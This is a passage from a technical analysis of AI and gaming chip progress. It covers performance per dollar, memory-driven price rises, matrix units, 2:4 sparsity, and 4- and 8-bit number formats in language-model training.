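Performance per dollar rose nearly sixfold over the first two periods together, or 19 percent a year, and a little over 20 percent a year after inflation. In the last period it rose 8 percent a year. The RTX 5070 cost about 10 percent more than the RTX 3070, but general prices rose by roughly a quarter, so the real gain per dollar was nearer 11 percent a year.

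The slowdown began before the AI boom. The RTX 2080 Ti of 2018 was 30 percent faster than its predecessor and over 40 percent more expensive. TechSpot mainly blames manufacturing, and estimates that a wafer on TSMC's leading process cost about $6,000 in 2016, $16,900 in 2020 and $29,000 in 2026. Nvidia used the same process for the RTX 5090 as for the RTX 4090, as TechSpot noted in its review. The new card was 30 percent faster and cost 25 percent more, so speed per dollar hardly changed.

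One way AI has changed gaming cards is that they now contain matrix units. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 21,760 ordinary cores at 2.41 GHz, which works out to 105 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second. It also lists 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, about 32 times as many. Games use the matrix units to sharpen images and to create extra frames, up to five for each frame the card renders in the usual way, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 50 Series* page. Gamers therefore get some benefit from AI research that a 32-bit figure doesn't measure, but they also pay for silicon that could have held more ordinary cores.

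Prices also changed. In November 2025 some cards still sold at about their launch price; TechSpot (2026) found the RTX 5060 for $290 in the United States. Then AI demand made memory scarce. By August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026), the average card cost 28 percent more than at launch, even excluding the RTX 5090, which had risen from $1,999 to $4,900. The dollar increases on Nvidia cards roughly tracked their memory: about $120 to $150 for cards with 8 gigabytes, $250 for those with 12 and $300 for most with 16. In *Nvidia RTX 50 graphics card prices climb*, Chen (2026) also reported higher wafer costs. In early November, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported a 35 percent rise over three months.

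These price increases reversed years of gains in performance per dollar. At its August price of $800 in the United States, the RTX 5070 offered slightly less gaming performance per dollar than the RTX 3070 had at launch in 2020. The RTX 5090's performance per dollar fell from 52 billion FLOP/s to 21 billion, below the 33 billion that AI Impacts found for the best-value card of 2017.

### A rate for chips without AI buyers

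The 2006–2016 trend needs correcting before it can be used to estimate progress in a future without AI buyers. Process nodes improved faster then, and wafer prices were flat or falling for most of the two decades before 2019. Because game performance depended almost entirely on transistors, these differences make the old trend too optimistic, probably by a lot.

The growth of gaming also makes it too optimistic. In the early 2000s, Nvidia could release a new generation about every year because enough gamers bought each one, whereas the RTX 5090 came more than two years after the RTX 4090. Gaming is still a large market, but its size is hard to judge from Nvidia's accounts because the company now reports gaming revenue together with workstations, robotics and other products, as spilled.gg's *Nvidia quietly drops gaming as a standalone segment in its investor reports* explains.

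Graphics was a mature field, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Designers had few new ideas left for drawing games faster, but they may still have some for neural networks. Those ideas would still be available if AI spending fell, so AI chips could improve faster than gaming cards did if someone still paid to build them. The figures for 2020 to 2025 may also be too low as a baseline, because AI companies were competing with gamers for advanced wafers and Nvidia's engineers.

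A defensible range for growth in performance per dollar is 10 to 25 percent a year. The top is about Epoch's rate for the best-value GPUs, and reaching it would require either a return to cheap process improvements or a good supply of new designs. The bottom is close to what gamers got between 2020 and 2025, after inflation. The lower half of the range seems more likely while wafer costs keep rising. Over ten years, the gain would be between 2.6-fold and 9-fold, compared with Belrose's 16-fold.

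That range describes steady progress at normal prices. If AI demand fell and memory became cheap again, gamers would also get a one-time gain. An RTX 5070 that went from $800 back to $549 would offer 46 percent more performance per dollar without any engineering improvement.

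## Matrix units and structured sparsity

The performance gap between Nvidia's AI chips and its graphics chips widened after 2017, when the company added matrix units, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. By 2024, these units had raised peak speed about 14-fold. In 2020, structured sparsity, which lets the same circuits skip zeros in a fixed pattern, doubled the advertised speed, but few users get this gain.

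### The energy cost of an instruction

Before a processor does arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the numbers involved. Dally estimates from energy figures for an old 45 nm process that this overhead uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on a GPU. One 16-bit multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules. A GPU that does one multiply-add per instruction therefore uses 20 times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic.

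A matrix unit spreads the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices produces 16 numbers, and each takes four multiply-adds, so one instruction does 64 multiply-adds.

| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic | Overhead | Overhead as share of total | Energy per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% | 31.5 pJ |
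| Four-part dot product | 4 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% | 9 pJ |
| 4×4 matrix multiply | 64 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% | 2.2 pJ |

Dally's own figures for overhead are 2,000, 500 and 22 percent. The first two compare overhead with arithmetic, but the third is close to overhead's share of the total. Compared with arithmetic, it would be 27 percent. Either way, the energy per multiply-add fell about 14-fold, in line with the gain in peak speed. The arithmetic itself used no less energy than before, at 1.7 picojoules per multiply-add inside the matrix instruction.

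In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Dally put the overhead of current GPUs at about 11 percent. A chip that eliminated it could do only about 12 percent more arithmetic with the same energy, so this source of gain is nearly exhausted.

### Google's first TPU

Google built a matrix unit two years before Nvidia did, and it was much larger than Nvidia's. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), Google had discussed special chips since 2006, but the few programs that suited them could run almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. Then a 2013 projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech-recognition neural networks would require Google to double its data centres. The company therefore started a chip for inference, aiming for ten times the cost-performance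 of GPUs, and had it in service 15 months later.

The core of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which does one 8-bit multiply-add per clock tick. The grid first loads a block of weights, one per cell. Inputs then enter from the left. At each tick, a cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the product to the running total from the cell above, and passes the input to the right and the new total down. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times, which saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic.

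Engineers call this design a systolic array. The idea was decades old, but *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) describes the TPU as the first commercially successful processor to use it. Instruction overhead almost disappears because a single TPU instruction can send a batch of 200 inputs through the grid, performing 13 million multiply-adds. Control circuits take up only 2 percent of the die.

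Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with Nvidia's K80 GPU and an Intel server processor on six programs that represented 95 percent of Google's inference work. On average the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The TPU and the K80 both used a 28 nm process, so none of the advantage over the GPU came from transistor scaling.

Not all of the TPU's advantage over the K80 came from its matrix unit. The TPU used 8-bit integers, while the K80 had to use longer floating-point numbers. The K80 was also a fairly weak baseline, because its design dated from 2012 and Google ran it with its clock boost turned off. Google excluded Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips because they lacked error protection for their internal memory. Slow memory held the TPU back on four of the six programs, though, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving it the K80's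 memory would have tripled its achieved speed.

### Nvidia's Tensor Cores

Nvidia introduced its matrix units, called Tensor Cores, in the V100. Patel and Chen (2025), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution*, report that the company added them only a few months before the design was due at the factory. The V100 is usefully compared with its predecessor, the P100, because both draw 300 watts and Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, assigns both to the 16 nm generation. Dally lists the P100 at 21 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and the V100 at 125, a nearly sixfold gain. Ordinary 32-bit speed rose about 1.4-fold, so the matrix units account for the remaining factor of about four.

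Some sources give the gain as 12-fold, including a lecture by Wang (2026) in *Modern Tensor Cores*. That figure seems to compare the V100's 16-bit speed with the P100's 32-bit speed, so it includes the gain from the shorter format.

Patel and Chen found that Nvidia then increased the size of its matrix units more than their number, because multiplying larger matrices takes more arithmetic for each number moved. The multiplication a program can request with one instruction grew from 256 multiply-adds on the V100 to 2,048 on the A100 and as many as 262,144 on the H100.

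The table compares each chip's matrix units with its ordinary circuits and leaves out the twofold gain from the shorter format. The figures for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, come from *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* in Tom's Hardware.

| Chip | Ordinary 32-bit, TFLOP/s | Matrix units, 16-bit, TFLOP/s | Advantage of matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 15 | 125 | 4 |
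| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 8 |
| GB200 (2024) | 90 | 2,500 | 14 |
| Rubin (2026) | 130 | 4,000 | 15 |

The advantage of matrix units doubled, nearly doubled again, and then almost stopped growing. NVIDIA reports that Rubin's Tensor Cores do twice as much work per clock cycle as Blackwell's because they take in twice as many numbers along the dimension summed in matrix multiplication. Since 16-bit speed rose only 60 percent, the doubling apparently applies to shorter formats.

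### How much further matrix units can go

One instruction performs 262,144 multiply-adds, so fetching and decoding it must already use only a tiny part of the energy. Most of the remaining 11 percent probably goes to reading the operands. Larger units could reduce this a little by using each operand more often, but Patel and Chen note that such units are partly idle when the matrices are small.

Reducing data movement on the chip could save more energy. In a research accelerator that Nvidia built for neural networks, Dally attributed 47 percent of the energy to the arithmetic circuits and the rest to buffers and data movement. Eliminating the buffer and data-movement energy entirely, which no design could do, would slightly more than double efficiency. Energy savings in the arithmetic itself would have to come mainly from shorter number formats.

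Designers could also build circuits for narrower operations than matrix multiplication, such as one kind of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. Dally argued against this in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk because researchers keep changing their models. Matrix multiplication is worth building into the hardware because nearly every model needs it.

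Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, makes a similar case with a simple model. A chip divides its resources between programmable circuits and specialized ones that are R times as efficient. A share S of the work must stay on the programmable circuits because it keeps changing and benefits from more computation. Moving a small slice of the chip to specialized circuits speeds up the other work in proportion to (1 − S)(R − 1) and slows the programmable work in proportion to S. The move pays only if:

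R > 1 ÷ (1 − S)

If 90 percent of the work has to stay programmable, specialized circuits must be at least ten times as efficient to justify any chip area. The model omits many factors that matter in a real chip, but it helps explain why GPUs and TPUs both use large, fairly general matrix units.

### Skipping zeros in a fixed pattern

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and researchers can often prune (delete) most of them without making the network less accurate. But deleting weights wherever they are small gives hardware little benefit, because the chip has to record where the remaining weights are and collect the matching inputs from scattered places in memory. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) reviews work in which networks with 95 percent of their weights removed sometimes ran no faster than the originals, or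 even slower.

Dally published the pruning idea with Song Han in 2015 and then spent four or five years looking for hardware that could exploit it. One failed design, SCNN, multiplied every nonzero weight by every nonzero input and then computed where each product belonged, which used too much energy. Forcing the zeros into a regular pattern worked. Nvidia's Ampere generation, which began with the A100, requires at least two zeros in every group of four consecutive weights, a rule known as 2:4 sparsity.

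Here is an invented row of eight weights, divided into two groups of four:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weight | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.05 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight after pruning | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Input | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The chip stores only the four surviving weights, each with a 2-bit label for its position within its group. It uses the labels to pick out the inputs at positions 0, 3, 5 and 6, and does four multiplications instead of eight. The result is 1.8 − 2.1 + 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.3. Because every group shrinks to the same size, the next weight is always at a predictable location, and the multipliers stay busy. Each group of four 16-bit weights takes 36 bits instead of 64, a saving of 44 percent.

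With all eight weights, the result would have been −0.8, so pruning changes what the network computes. Mishra and colleagues repair the damage by training a second time:

1. Train the network normally.
2. Set the two smallest weights in each group of four to zero.
3. Repeat the whole training run, starting from the surviving weights and keeping the zeros at zero.

Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications in its data sheets as if the chip had done them. The A100's listed 16-bit speed therefore doubles from 312 to 624 TFLOP/s, although its circuits do no more multiplications per second.

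### Speed and accuracy in practice

Mishra and colleagues found that structured sparsity nearly doubled the speed of large matrix multiplications on an A100 with 8-bit integers, but helped small ones less. A whole model speeds up less than its multiplications do. If multiplications take 80 percent of the running time, doubling their speed makes the model 1.67 times as fast. On the H100, Patel and Chen found that sparse multiplications ran at far less than twice the speed of dense ones, which they attributed to poorly optimized software and the chip's power limit.

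Accuracy held up well in Nvidia's tests. ResNet-50, an image classifier, scored 76.2 percent with 2:4 sparsity and 76.1 percent without it. BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, scored 91.9 on a question-answering test with and without sparsity. Small networks with few weights to spare did worse at first. MobileNet v2 fell from 71.6 to 69.6 percent. It recovered completely when the researchers reordered its weights before pruning so that fewer large ones landed in the same group. Some image generators got noticeably worse, including one that sharpens low-resolution pictures.

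These tests favor the sparse networks, which received twice as much training as the ordinary networks they matched. The networks are tiny compared with current language models, whose developers would be very reluctant to pay for a second full training run. Mishra and colleagues thought a chip's users could recover the cost through months of cheaper inference, and left shorter retraining methods to future work.

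Sparsity helps even less during training. Adjusting the weights also requires multiplying by the transposed weight matrix, so the zeros must fit the 2:4 pattern along both rows and columns. The best pattern may also change as training proceeds.

Patel and Chen report that by mid-2025 most AI labs were not using 2:4 sparsity in production, apart from Chinese labs and a few experimental projects. The others preferred shorter number formats and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. According to SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year*, Nvidia's headline speeds include sparsity "which no one uses". That is an exaggeration, but for most buyers the 5,000-fold gain should be divided by the factor of two that Dally credits to sparsity, leaving a gain of about 2,500-fold.

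### Blackwell and Rubin

For 4-bit numbers, Blackwell uses a more restrictive pattern that divides every eight weights into four neighboring pairs and requires two whole pairs to be zero. In the example above, 0.9 and −0.1 would have to be either both kept or both set to zero. Recording the positions of pairs instead of single weights halves the position data, which matters more when each weight has only 4 bits. However, it gives developers less freedom to keep the important weights.

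Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 update, is faster than earlier Blackwell chips even without sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300 at 14,000 TFLOP/s in dense 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 10,000 for the earlier chips, a 40 percent gain that requires no pruning.

Rubin is a more serious attempt to make sparsity useful, because it can apply the 2:4 pattern to numbers that the model computes as it runs, as well as to weights. In attention, the model computes a score for each pair of tokens. It then turns the scores into proportions, a step called softmax, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from the tokens. Most scores have almost no effect on the average. According to NVIDIA, Rubin can compute all the scores and then compress them into the 2:4 pattern, so softmax and the averaging step process only half as many. The chip finds the pattern while the model runs, so developers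 don't have to retrain the model.

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia said those two steps run about twice as fast, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The multiplication that produces the scores still runs in full and is about as large as the averaging step, so total matrix work in attention falls by about a quarter. Users can also turn on sparsity for the model's other layers, and Nvidia expects most models to need no changes. Nvidia's benchmark scores with sparsity were close to those without it. The company also showed two nearly identical generated portraits, but ServeTheHome noted that they were a single handpicked example.

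Sparsity now adds less to Nvidia's advertised speed. Tom's Hardware lists Rubin at 50,000 TFLOP/s for 4-bit inference with sparsity and 35,000 for training, a difference of 43 percent, compared with 100 percent on earlier chips. But if Rubin's sparsity feature works as well as Nvidia expects, many more buyers will get this smaller speedup than ever got the full doubling.

### Science, games and phones

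Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers (FP64) because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Nvidia designed the A100 partly for scientists, with Tensor Cores that also handle 64-bit arithmetic. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell. The B300 has fewer than eight 64-bit cores in each processor block, compared with 32 in the A100.

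Nvidia gave up 64-bit performance to make room for short formats, which AI buyers want more. AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 63 times as fast as the B300 in 64-bit arithmetic and 12 percent faster in 16-bit, though it drew 27 percent more power. One chip can evidently serve both AI buyers and those who need 64-bit arithmetic, so the decline reflects Nvidia's priorities more than a technical limit. Nvidia has also cut performance on 8-bit integers, an AI format, because developers now prefer other formats. The A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, while Rubin, released six years later, can do 250 trillion.

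Rubin partly reverses the decline in FP64 throughput, with 33 TFLOP/s. Nvidia also rates it at 200 TFLOP/s for 64-bit matrix multiplication that software emulates on the low-precision units. The emulation helps scientists whose programs mostly multiply large matrices, but not those who need 64-bit arithmetic for other calculations.

Gamers are a more natural market for matrix units, which have sharpened images on Nvidia's gaming cards since 2018. Lu argues that this use will grow. A card draws realistic lighting by tracing simulated light rays through the scene, but the image is grainy if it traces only a few rays per pixel. Once a neural network can clean up the grain, a better network improves the picture more than extra rays, which add little.

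Phone and laptop processors also contain matrix hardware, usually in a block called a neural processing unit (NPU). Jon Peddie Research's *Part III The Evolution to AI GPUs* describes chipmakers putting similar units on the same die as the GPU and CPU. Demand for these processors would help preserve knowledge of matrix units, but the chips are small and have tight power limits. Their buyers would not pay for a 1,000-watt accelerator.

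### What a fall in AI demand would change

Chipmakers have already achieved the gain from matrix units. Google had them in service in 2015, Nvidia added them in 2017, AMD in 2020 and Intel in 2022. At a Computer History Museum event described in the museum's *The Silicon Gold Rush* (2026), the computer architect David Patterson compared the similar designs of AI chips to convergent evolution. Because so many companies know how to build matrix units, anyone who still wanted to run neural networks after a collapse in AI spending would keep the factor of 14. At most, a company selling mainly to scientists might shrink the matrix units to make room for 64-bit circuits.

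Some of the potential gain from sparsity remains unrealized because few people use the circuits that already support it. Every Nvidia data-centre GPU since the A100 can skip zeros in the 2:4 pattern. A method of pruning large language models that takes little computation and doesn't reduce accuracy could make chips that customers already own up to twice as fast at some of their work. Developing such a method would take researchers and computing time but no new chip, so it could happen even during a long slump in chip sales.

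Going beyond 2:4 would require new hardware. In 2022 Dally suggested keeping only 25 or 10 percent of the values, which would cut the multiplications to a quarter or a tenth. He cautioned in the same slides that the energy used to handle irregular data easily outweighs the savings, so the real gains would be much smaller. Customers outside AI have little reason to fund this work. A scientist can't usually delete half the numbers in a matrix and retrain the simulation to compensate, and Nvidia's sparsity circuits don't support 64-bit numbers. Games might use sparser networks to sharpen images, but they would probably adopt a design that AI buyers had already paid for. Without those buyers, development of new sparsity hardware would probably slow sharply or stop.

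## Number formats from 32 bits to 4

Shorter number formats account for the largest share of Dally's 5,000-fold gain. He counts them as a factor of 32, or about eight if only speed is counted. Between 2016 and 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips moved from 32-bit arithmetic to 16, 8 and then 4 bits. Each step means the arithmetic requires fewer resources but the numbers are less precise, so developers have to check whether models still train properly.

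### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number is stored in a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits give a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the position between that power and the next. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², so the exponent stands for 2 and the mantissa for 0.625. More exponent bits widen the range of sizes a format can represent, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighboring values. Format names often give these bit counts, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

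| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between values just above 1 | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1/8,388,608 | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1/1,024 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1/128 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1/8 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1/4 | 9 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1/2 | 4 |

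To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. Each mantissa also has a leading 1 that the format does not store, so an FP32 multiplier combines 24 bits with 24 bits and forms 576 one-bit products. An FP4 multiplier forms four. The quadratic saving that Dally described depends only on the length of the mantissa, so BF16 needs fewer one-bit products than FP16 although both have 16 bits. Memory and wires still have to carry every bit, so going from FP32 to FP4 cuts data traffic only eightfold, compared with 144-fold for one-bit products.

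### From FP32 to FP8

Training a network means computing a gradient for each weight, which measures how much a small change in the weight would change the model's error. Many gradients are tiny, and FP16 rounds the smallest to zero because it has only five exponent bits. Developers therefore had to multiply the error by a large constant before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same constant afterwards. BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits of FP32 and shortens the mantissa instead. Training tolerates low precision much better than a narrow range, and BF16 became the usual format for large language models.

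Nvidia's Hopper chips added FP8 in 2022, but according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open large model had used it for training before DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. A single scale factor for a whole layer would have left many values badly rounded, so DeepSeek used a separate one for every 128 activations (the numbers passing through the network) and every 128-by-128 block of weights. Hopper's matrix units also kept only about 14 bits when adding up products. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) describes how DeepSeek worked around this by moving the running totals to FP32 after every four matrix instructions.

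DeepSeek first tried the method by training models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, within 0.25 percent of the loss with BF16. *To FP8 and Back Again* treats this custom work as evidence that earlier FP8 methods had not been worth using, and calls for rigorous tests of whether new ones match BF16.

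### Rounding a block to FP4

An FP4 number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. The table shows eight invented numbers, including an outlier of 12, rounded to FP4 in three ways.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.6 | −0.23 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 12 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| No scale factor | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 1 |
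| One scale factor for all eight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| One scale factor for each four | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 |

Without a scale factor, the format cuts 12 to 6, its largest value. With a shared scale factor of 2, the chip divides all eight numbers by 2, which turns the 12 into 6, then rounds them and multiplies by 2. This preserves the outlier, but five of the other seven numbers become zero. Giving each group of four its own scale factor (0.1 and 2) limits the large rounding errors to the outlier's group, and the first four numbers stay close to their original values.

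MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and only allows scale factors that are powers of two. The first group above would have to use 0.125 instead of 0.1, and its largest number would be read back as 0.5 instead of 0.6. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale factor in FP8, which has a value within 2 percent of 0.1. FP8 covers a much smaller range than MXFP4's scale factors, so NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale factor for the whole matrix. This scales the largest number in the matrix to 2,688, the largest FP4 value times the largest FP8 value.

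NVFP4's finer scaling improves training. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each format. The final loss was about 2.5 percent above BF16 with MXFP4 and 1.5 percent above it with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so an NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits, as Dally pointed out in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk. He also credited NVFP4's accuracy to clipping, or capping outliers so that the remaining numbers get finer steps. He estimated that this makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Nvidia's training method, however, chooses each scale factor so that the largest number in the block fits, so it doesn't rely on clipping.

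### Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test

Nvidia's main experiment trained a 12-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 run used four techniques:

1. Keep sensitive layers in BF16. The researchers left the first two and the last eight of the model's 62 stages in BF16, about 16 percent of its linear layers (the ones that multiply by a weight matrix). When they put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss shot up and did not recover.
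2. Spread out the outliers. A random Hadamard transform replaces 16 numbers with sums and differences of them. A four-number version would turn the group containing 12 into 6.5, −6.3, 6.0 and −5.2, so no single number dominates the scale factor. The chip transforms both inputs of a multiplication, and the mixing cancels out in the product. The researchers did this only when computing the gradients of the weights.
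3. Use square blocks for weights. Training runs a forward pass, which makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes gradients. The backward pass flips the weight matrix on its side, so blocks of 16 along a row would give a weight one rounded value going forward and another going back. Blocks of 16 by 16 give the same value both ways.
4. Round gradients at random. Ordinary rounding always turns a scaled gradient of 0.1 into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.1.

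The model used FP4 for the inputs of most large matrix multiplications, where it saves the most. Much of the model stayed in higher-precision formats, such as BF16 or FP32 for the attention calculations and FP32 for the master copy of the weights.

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
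| MATH (competition problems) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

The near-tie on MMLU-Pro that Nvidia highlights is probably partly luck, since the other scores differ by up to about three points in either direction. The NVFP4 model also scored lower on both coding tests, which the researchers suspected was noise. Loss is a steadier measure. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for most of the run, and the gap grew to slightly over 1.5 percent near the end. Switching to BF16 for the last part of training can narrow that gap.

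The researchers also removed the techniques one at a time from the partly trained model after 3.4 trillion tokens. Each removal made the loss worse, although training remained stable with only the last four stages in BF16.

### The largest 4-bit runs

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Nvidia's test therefore took:

6 × 12 billion × 10 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

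The same paper puts frontier training runs at tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP, or roughly 10²⁵ to a few times 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 140 times as much compute as the test.

In 2026 Nvidia used the format for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained in NVFP4 from start to finish on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes what Nvidia believes is the largest stable 4-bit run so far. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, so the estimates below include only those weights.

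| Run | Weights used per token | Tokens | Compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2025 test | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

Ultra used about nine times as much compute as the 2025 test, but only one-fifteenth of 10²⁶ FLOP. A complete second run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia's engineers took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average, the copies' loss was less than 0.4 percent lower than the NVFP4 model's. This probably understates the true gap, because a brief switch to BF16 may not recover everything that 4-bit training lost.

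### Predicting the loss from small runs

A developer would rather not spend 10²⁶ FLOP to learn whether a format works. The cheaper approach is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many small runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models and fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, P the number of bits, and the other letters are constants:

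loss = A × [N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³]^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

The term in square brackets is an effective parameter count. Training in fewer bits has the same effect on the loss as making the model smaller, so a developer can compensate by adding parameters. By this formula, the best precision is around 7 or 8 bits regardless of the budget.

Other researchers found that shorter formats could do better. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the best precision between 4 and 8 bits, and *QuEST* (2025), which uses an improved training method, puts it at about 4. A scaling law fitted to one training method can evidently give the wrong precision for a better method.

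Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, added a term for error that more parameters and data cannot remove. They explain this error with a model that has a single weight, which should ideally be 0.25 but must be rounded to a whole number. Training keeps a precise master copy of the weight. As that copy drifts up and down, the rounded weight cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0, which averages exactly 0.25. But the model always runs with either 0 or 1, and the loss never settles, even at the level the best whole number would give.

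The law, fitted to models of up to 640 million parameters, predicted the loss of a 910-million-parameter model to within about 0.06 percent on average. Using 4-bit numbers in the forward pass raised the loss of a 430-million-parameter model by about 1 percent, while using them in the backward pass raised it by about half as much. The backward pass also accounts for two-thirds of the arithmetic, so it is the better place to start using FP4.

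Their law also implies that longer formats are better for larger compute budgets, because the permanent error from low precision matters more as the other errors shrink. If NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16, and the 8-bit block format MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast, then MXFP8 gives the better model above about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Nemotron 3 Ultra used 130 times that much. Nvidia may have accepted a slightly worse model by training it in NVFP4, or the law may not extend that far, since the largest training run used to fit it took only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt the law at that scale, showing that low precision need not cause a permanent error in a simplified model with stochastic rounding.

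### Failures that appear late

Scaling laws assume that training goes smoothly. The main argument for large tests is that some formats work for a long time and then fail:

- The team behind the open model *Apertus* (2025) switched an 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training ran 26 percent faster and looked stable for another 300 billion tokens. Then the loss rose, and the team went back to the earlier format.
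- Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens and found instabilities that shorter runs had missed. They traced them to SwiGLU, a common component of language models that gradually amplifies outliers.
- Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, improved Nvidia's method but found that an 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens if every linear layer used NVFP4. The ranking of different methods also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first.

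Nemotron 3 Ultra's training broke down twice. The first breakdown came after about 8 trillion tokens, because the engineers had switched from FP32 to BF16 for adding up some of the gradients. BF16 has so few mantissa bits that a small addition can be lost to rounding (256 + 0.5 is still 256), and training recovered when they returned to FP32. The second breakdown came at about 16 trillion tokens, and they never found the cause. Switching everything to BF16 did not prevent it, which suggests that FP4 arithmetic was not the direct cause. But 16 trillion tokens of 4-bit training had already shaped the weights, and without a BF16 model trained from the start for comparison, nobody can rule out that FP4 contributed. The engineers went back to the 15-trillion-token mark, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight update) early, and ended training at 20 trillion tokens.

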